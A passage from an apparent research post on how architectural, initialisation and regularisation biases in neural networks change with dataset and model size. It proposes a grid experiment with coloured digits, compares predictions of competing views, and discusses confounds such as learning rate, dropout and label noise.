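| Transformer, hierarchy | Embedding of 16, 64 and 256 | 69, 100 and 100% |

The doubling rule competes with a rule that adds a fixed number of symbols. In the composition task, the network must apply "thrice" to a symbol that never followed it in training. In the hierarchy task, it must pick out the middle symbol of a nested string, whatever that symbol's position. The small effect of model size therefore applies to which rule a network prefers, and much less to how reliably it follows that rule.

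Perfect agreement with a rule is a crude measure, because networks often follow rules imperfectly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also used description length. They estimated it much as Marty and colleagues did, by adding up a network's loss as it learned new examples labelled according to each rule. The rule with the lower total is the one the network is more biased towards.

This measure showed that more data can make the biases of two architectures differ more. In the composition task, the networks saw "thrice" with 6, 24 or 36 of 40 symbols. With 6, both convolutional networks and transformers favoured memorisation. With 36, the convolutional networks favoured composition (1.4 nats, against 49.9 for memorisation), while the transformers still favoured memorisation (6.4 nats, against 147.8 for composition). In a version with 1,000 symbols, the convolutional networks composed almost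 perfectly after about 20 examples of "thrice" and the LSTMs without attention did so after more than 600, but the transformers barely changed with more examples.

This only appears to contradict Shah's rule, because the additional examples never ruled out either answer for the remaining symbols. Likewise, adding a doubled copy of an existing example in linear regression leaves the same solutions available. We can expect the rule to hold only for data that help decide between the possible answers.

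### A grid of data and model sizes

A decisive experiment would train networks at every combination of several dataset sizes and model sizes, with two settings of one inductive bias at each combination. The coloured digits that Marty and colleagues used would suit it well. Five datasets, from 200 to 51,200 images, and five network widths would give 25 combinations, with each step multiplying the images or parameters by about four. With ten random seeds for each setting, that is 500 small networks. Smaller datasets should be subsets of larger ones, as in Zhouluo's study, and both settings should use the same images.

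Two networks can disagree just because their seeds differ, so we have to subtract that disagreement. Let d(A, B) be the average squared difference between the probabilities predicted by a network with setting A and one with setting B. Let d(A, A) and d(B, B) be the same average for two networks that share a setting but not a seed. The sensitivity to the bias is then

S = d(A, B) − ½[d(A, A) + d(B, B)]

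S equals the squared difference between the average predictions under the two settings. If the three averages are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08, S is 0.03, so most of the apparent difference between the settings comes from the seeds. The grid should also include d(A, A), which measures sensitivity to the random seed.

The test images should include some whose colour points to one label and shape to the other. If shape matches the label in every training image but colour in only 75 per cent, the remaining quarter are evidence that shape is the better guide, and more data should make this clearer. No amount of data can show which is the better guide if colour and shape always agree in training. Shah's rule predicts a clear fall in sensitivity only in the first case. To find out which feature causes a disagreement, experimenters can shuffle the colours among the test images and measure how far accuracy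 drops, as Marty and colleagues did.

The grid needs repeating for different kinds of bias. Varying the scale of the starting weights would be closest to the linear regression case. To test architecture, the experiment could vary the activation function, the operation applied to each unit's output, without changing the number of parameters. Teney and Hartmann (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that untrained networks' preference for simple functions depends on such components and isn't inherent to neural networks. Varying weight decay would test regularisation.

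### What each view predicts

The view that evhub rejected is only about data and models growing together. The first row gives the strongest version of that view, in which more data and larger models each reduce sensitivity separately.

| View | More data | More parameters | Both in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases become negligible | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Shah's rule | Falls | Rises | Undetermined |
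| Lowest at the threshold (evhub) | Falls to the threshold, then rises | Falls to the threshold, then rises | No steady fall |
| Levels off at large width | Falls | Changes, then stays flat | Falls once networks are wide |

The first view and Shah's rule predict different results when parameters are added past the threshold. Shah's rule and evhub's differ on the effect of adding data after a network can no longer fit all its examples. The grid therefore has to extend well past the threshold in both directions, and the threshold has to be located by measuring training error.

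To see why Shah's rule does not determine the last column, suppose that a bias is worth r examples, so that its share of a prediction is r/(r + D). A starting guess worth r measurements has the same weight when it is averaged with D actual measurements. The table starts from a share of 50 per cent and shows how that share changes under three assumptions about how r depends on model size.

| How r grows | 100 times the data | 100 times the parameters | 100 times both |
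|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| As the square root of N | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| In proportion to N | 1% | 99% | 50% |

The last two rows both obey Shah's rule, but when data and parameters grow together, the bias loses most of its influence in one and none in the other. Linear regression behaves like the last row, since the share of the starting weights that survives training depends only on D/N. Hernandez and colleagues' formula for the benefit of pretraining is closer to the middle row. A grid that showed only the direction of each change would therefore not settle how much influence the bias keeps when both grow. The grid has to measure how fast sensitivity rises with N compared with how fast it falls with D.

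The first row corresponds to levelling off. If very wide networks approach a fixed function for each dataset, as random feature models do, widening them further adds nothing, and increasing both model size and dataset size has the same effect as adding data alone. But a share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it has to flatten eventually even if r keeps growing. A plateau is therefore evidence for this view only if it lies well below 100 per cent.

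Epoch AI's figures imply that laboratories have raised the ratio for open-weight language models from roughly 20 tokens per active parameter to about 400. If r were N/5, as in the earlier ridge regression example, the bias's share would fall from about 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. On this arithmetic, the view that biases become negligible is right about the average prediction.

It could still be wrong about rare questions. If only one example in 10,000 bears on some feature, the bias's share for that feature in ridge regression would be 99 per cent at 20 examples per parameter and still 83 per cent at 400. Nobody knows whether language models follow this calculation. The idea could be tested on a small scale with the coloured digits, by lowering the share of training images in which colour and shape conflict from 25 per cent to 1 per cent and seeing whether sensitivity at each dataset size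 rises accordingly.

### Confounds

Kim and colleagues found that the best learning rate changes with model size, but Zhouluo used 0.001 throughout. With 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell from 28.1 per cent for ResNet18 to 16.9 per cent for ResNet152, barely above the plain network's 16.1. The deeper network may have needed more images, or only a different learning rate. In every cell of the grid, each setting of the bias should get its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials.

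The best of those trials should be chosen using images outside the test set. Zhouluo instead reported the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, from a single seed. For ResNet18 on all of CIFAR-10, the paper gives both 85.6 and 86.8 per cent in what appear to be identical settings, so gaps of about one percentage point are weak evidence of a real difference.

**Training loss.** Two networks may disagree because one has learned less of the training data. Comparing them only at equal loss, as Chiang and colleagues did, controls for this but can hide part of an optimiser's effect. Reporting disagreement both at equal loss and at the end of training is safer. Kharitonov and Chaabouni left out settings in which fewer than 70 per cent of networks learned the training examples. This avoids mistaking a failure to learn for a preference, but it removed every ten-layer transformer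 and convolutional network from their comparison.

A preference that seems to come from the architecture may depend on a regularisation setting. LSTMs without attention always learned to count when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off half the units at each step, but none counted perfectly without it. An earlier study found that LSTMs don't favour hierarchical rules. Kharitonov and Chaabouni got different results, and they think the earlier study's low dropout explains the difference. The grid should therefore be run once with the same regularisation in every cell, to isolate the effect of size, and once with regularisation tuned for each cell, which is closer to what developers do.

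**Label noise.** Wrong labels exaggerate the peak in test error, as *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* points out, but they needn't change sensitivity to the starting weights. In linear regression, the part of the solution that comes from the starting weights doesn't depend on the labels. With 1.1 parameters per example, removing the noise in the earlier example lowers the error from 10.45 to 0.45, but 9 per cent of the starting weights' influence remains with or without the noise. Running the grid with correct labels and again with 20 per cent wrong would show whether deep networks also keep the same sensitivity while their error changes.

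Two networks with the same number of parameters can have very different biases if they differ in depth and width. One 512-by-512 layer, for example, has as many weights as four 256-by-256 layers. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies networks that reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements by multiplying several matrices together. It proves that random sampling gets worse with width until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data. It also proves that, with linear layers and suitably scaled weights, random sampling gets better with depth until its reconstruction is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments. Adding parameters can therefore increase or eliminate the optimiser's benefit on the same task, depending on whether they add width or depth, so experiments need a separate grid for each.

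### Measuring bias in bits

One could also estimate the required bias in bits for each cell from the share of functions that reach a target test error, as Boopathy and colleagues did for four tasks. They drew functions either by training 100 networks, each with nine layers of 512 units, from different starting weights, or by sampling 100,000 functions, constrained to fit the training data, from a very flexible kernel method.

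| Task | Bits required, kernel | Bits required, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a pendulum | 29 | 1 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327 |
| Omniglot (characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,926 |

By this measure, choosing a neural network instead of the kernel method supplies about 2,500 of the bits that MNIST requires. Specific architectures add much less on the same task. DenseNet, a strong convolutional network, supplied 7 bits on CIFAR-10, and several simpler designs supplied none.

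The larger numbers depend heavily on extrapolation. A sample of a hundred networks can measure probabilities down to about one in a hundred, or 6.6 bits. To reach 327 bits, Boopathy and colleagues fitted a curve to the networks' test errors and read the probability from its extreme tail. The result also depends on the target error, which would have to be the same in every cell of the grid. They used one network size and one training set per task, so they did not test how the requirement changes with N or D. The measure is also closer to benefit than to sensitivity, because it measures the information needed to reach a low error, not whether two networks with that error agree.

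Strength of preference, the missing measurement, could be measured in untrained networks. Teney and Hartmann drew weights at random and examined how complex the resulting functions were. Doing this at each width in the grid would help explain a rise in sensitivity. If wider networks favour some functions more strongly before training, the preference itself has grown. If they don't, sensitivity more likely rises because the same data constrain a larger network less.
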